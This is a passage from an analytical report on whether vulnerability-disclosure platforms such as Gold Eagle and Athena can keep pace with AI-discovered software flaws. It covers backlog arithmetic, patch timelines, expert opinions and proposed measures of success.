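The total of 135 days, or about four and a half months, is only a rough estimate because it adds a limit, an average and a median. The head start is four to seven months, so the platforms would be too slow if it is four months and in time for only half of the cases if it is seven. The total also assumes that a maintainer writes a fix at all, and maintainers had patched only 12% of Anthropic's reports by November.

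Installing patches takes almost four fifths of the total time, and it is the stage the platforms do least to shorten. If a very good clearinghouse cut validation to two days and halved the time to fix, it would save 19 days, slightly less than the 21 days saved by getting operators to install patches 20% sooner.

Moody's combined all sectors, and hospitals and utilities probably patch more slowly than the median, because they depend on their vendors' updates and run some machines that they cannot patch. One critic of open-weight releases, in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The figures also predate the summer's flood of patches, which gave the same staff more to install. They use data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years.

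Athena's network partners can help by blocking some attacks before anyone installs a patch. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a longer-term possibility, that organisations might use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for the vendor. This would remove the slowest part of the hospital's wait, but somebody would have to take responsibility for a medical viewer that the hospital's own software had rewritten, and a hospital with one IT employee is badly placed to do so.

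### A backlog at 870 findings a day

The table above leaves out the time findings spend waiting in a queue. Chainguard reported that Athena's intake grew by about 20,000 findings in the 23 days after its launch, or roughly 870 a day. If a team could check 200 findings a day, including contacting the maintainers and following up, the backlog would grow by about 670 a day. The actual growth depends on how many findings need the team's full attention.

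| Findings that need full attention | Per day | Backlog after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 870 | 60,300 |
| All except duplicates, at Akrites' estimate of 30% | 609 | 36,810 |
| Only those rated critical or high (42% at Athena) | 365 | 14,850 |
| All except duplicates, if four in five are duplicates | 174 | None |
| One in fifty | 17 | None |

Removing duplicates clears the queue only if more than 77% of the findings are duplicates, and nothing the platforms have published suggests a share that high. Severity ratings don't clear it either, because too many findings are rated high.

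If only one in fifty flaws needs action, the team has plenty of time to handle them, but it first has to work out which ones they are. It could take a quick look at all 870 if each look took no more than about a fifth of the time of a full case. One in fifty is a cautious guess. Google saw attackers use only one in 431 of the flaws published this year, and VulnCheck, which counts more broadly, puts the share at about 1.4%, or one in 71.

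AI could do the quick look, and perhaps the full check too, but findings would then queue for the people who write the fixes. Between late May and early November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day to open-source projects, whose maintainers patched about three a day. Faster checking would only make their backlog grow sooner. An AI checker also makes mistakes. If it wrongly discarded one real finding in ten, as the models did in Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, and its error rate was no lower for important findings, the team would lose nearly two a day that needed action.

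The rate of 870 a day may have been a launch peak, since Chainguard's published total did not change between July and mid-September. Even so, after 23 days at that rate, the team would have 15,410 findings waiting and would need another 77 days to clear them, even if nothing new arrived.

### What people expect from the platforms

Alex Stamos and Katie Moussouris expect little from Gold Eagle soon. Moussouris is mainly concerned about capacity. She told Cybersecurity Dive that what one organisation can handle is "far below the list of all critical infrastructure software and key open source packages", and advised the government to build up slowly. In her Luta Security post, she calls a disclosure programme that lacks the internal means to deal with reports "an organism without a digestive system". The evidence so far supports her. CERT/CC is short of analysts, Athena's first disclosures came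 more than two months late, and Gold Eagle has published no results.

Others see value in ranking flaws and warning about them, even if the platforms fix very little themselves. Bob Costello, the former CISA official, told GovCIO Media & Research that defenders have to add context to AI's findings and set an order for patching, all "at machine speed". According to Cybersecurity Dive, Gold Eagle could also push the software industry to release patches more often, which would shorten the longest step. But Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, thinks companies will hold back unfixed flaws until the government spells out how it will protect those who report them.

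The last row of the backlog table is the best argument for ranking, and Google's ratings partly support it. Google rated 58% of the flaws that AI probably found as medium-risk, compared with 28% of the others, but rated only about 3% of each group as high-risk. If those ratings are right, AI is adding a lot of moderately urgent work without raising the share that is very urgent. Google thinks this pattern mostly reflects where researchers point their AI tools, so it could change.

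Platforms may have only days to warn users about a flaw. An AI agent from the security firm Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let an attacker run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). A ranked warning on the first day would have helped BeyondTrust's customers more than a perfect list a month later, especially customers who could patch or disconnect the software that same day.

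Jay Gazlay of CISA thinks attention to new flaws can distract from how break-ins happen. According to MeriTalk, he said in October that attackers are "still just walking in by the tools they know how to use". He recommended stronger identity checks, dividing networks into separate parts and watching what data leaves important systems. Mandiant (2026) likewise calls the fundamentals "mission critical", and its investigators found that persuading people over the phone to give up access had become the second most common way attackers got in.

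In Mandiant's data, though, attackers still most often got in by exploiting a software flaw. The three flaws they used most in 2025 were in products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, according to SecurityWeek. These companies have large security teams, so a clearinghouse for small open-source libraries would not have helped with those flaws. Gold Eagle could have helped only if somebody had found them early and reported them there.

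It is harder to say whether attackers are already using AI to find flaws. Attacks on flaws without a patch rose only from 8 to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offers two explanations for the small rise. Either AI is not yet good at finding important new flaws, or attackers are finding many and keeping them hidden. He thinks the second is less likely because so many defenders are searching too. The first looks weak given the flaws that Mythos and the PHP audit found. A third possibility is that most attackers lacked good enough models. If so, the open releases since August will change that.

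The sceptics are right that the platforms will come too late to help most machines before the next wave of flaws. Ranking flaws and warning operators early could still protect some operators before then, if they can act on a warning within days.

### Will the flaws run out?

If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create them, the flood of discoveries should end. Moussouris writes of a "promised calm of bug rarity" after the current surge. But AI also writes a lot of code, which could introduce new flaws.

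Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that current models can find. If its makers fix 50 a month and their new code adds 20, they clear the backlog in about 33 months. If AI lets them write three times as much code with the same number of mistakes per line, new code adds 60 flaws a month and the backlog grows. But if a model also checks every change before release and catches 80% of the new flaws, only 12 a month get through, and the backlog is gone in about 26 months. The result depends more on checking new code than on how much of it AI writes. A stronger model would raise the starting number, because it could find old flaws that current models miss.

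The real data fit either outcome:

- Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox in the spring, yet GLM-5.3 broke into all six releases that Epoch AI tried in the autumn. Chrome, which had 433 fixes in a single July update, held out. The difference might come from the fixing or from the way Google built the browser.
- Microsoft broke its record for monthly patches three times in a row. Its engineers may be emptying an old stock faster, or the stock may be growing.
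- About 7% of Athena's findings were in packages more than five years old. That hints that newer code supplies most of the flaws, but Chainguard has not said how much old code its members searched.
- Google counted more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software published between January and August 2026, compared with fewer than 600 in all of 2025. New kinds of software clearly add flaws. But this is software for running AI, and Google did not count how much of it AI had written.

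CVE records have no standard tag even for flaws that AI found, so researchers can't use them to trace flaws that AI introduced. A new field, filled in by the vendor, would let researchers start to trace them.

The platforms could estimate the stock of flaws themselves with a method biologists use to count fish. If two independent searches of a program each find 100 flaws and 40 are the same, the program probably contains about 100 × 100 ÷ 40 = 250. If the overlap rises to 80 the next year, the estimate falls to 125. The true number would be higher, because two models tend to miss the same difficult flaws, but the trend would still be informative. Akrites and Athena already merge duplicates, so they have the data they need. A rising share of duplicates is a nuisance for maintainers, but it may also be the first sign that the stock is shrinking.

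### How to tell whether the platforms helped

Some of the baselines that Moussouris called for already exist, along with a few others that fit the platforms' promises.

| Measure | Baseline | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers first used after a patch existed | About 7 a month | January to August 2026 |
| Median time to patch | 87 days if attackers are using the flaw, 107 if not | February 2026 data |
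| Reported flaws fixed in the original project | 12% of Anthropic's reports | 2 November 2026 |
| Duplicates among incoming reports | About 30% at Akrites | August 2026 |
| Fixed bugs that return | None published | |

The first row comes closest to measuring what the platforms are meant to achieve, but its monthly count is small and therefore noisy. If the true rate stayed at 7 a month, chance alone would produce a month with 3 or fewer about once a year. Google's researchers similarly warn that a single vendor's patch schedule or one group's campaign can move the monthly count. A year's total would be much more reliable. At the current rate it would be about 84, and a fall to 60 would be unlikely to happen by chance.

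If CISA persuades operators to ignore flaws that pose little risk, they will patch those flaws later or never, and the median time to patch will get worse even though the advice is working. The time to patch flaws that a platform has marked as urgent is a more useful measure.

Even a real improvement might have another cause, such as weekly browser updates or cheaper AI tools for operators. Isolating the platforms' effect would require comparing flaws that went through a platform with similar ones that did not. Gold Eagle could make such a comparison with little extra work. Its analysts will never be able to send every warning on the same day, so when two flaws look equally urgent, they could choose at random which warning to send first, then check whether earlier warnings led to earlier patching.
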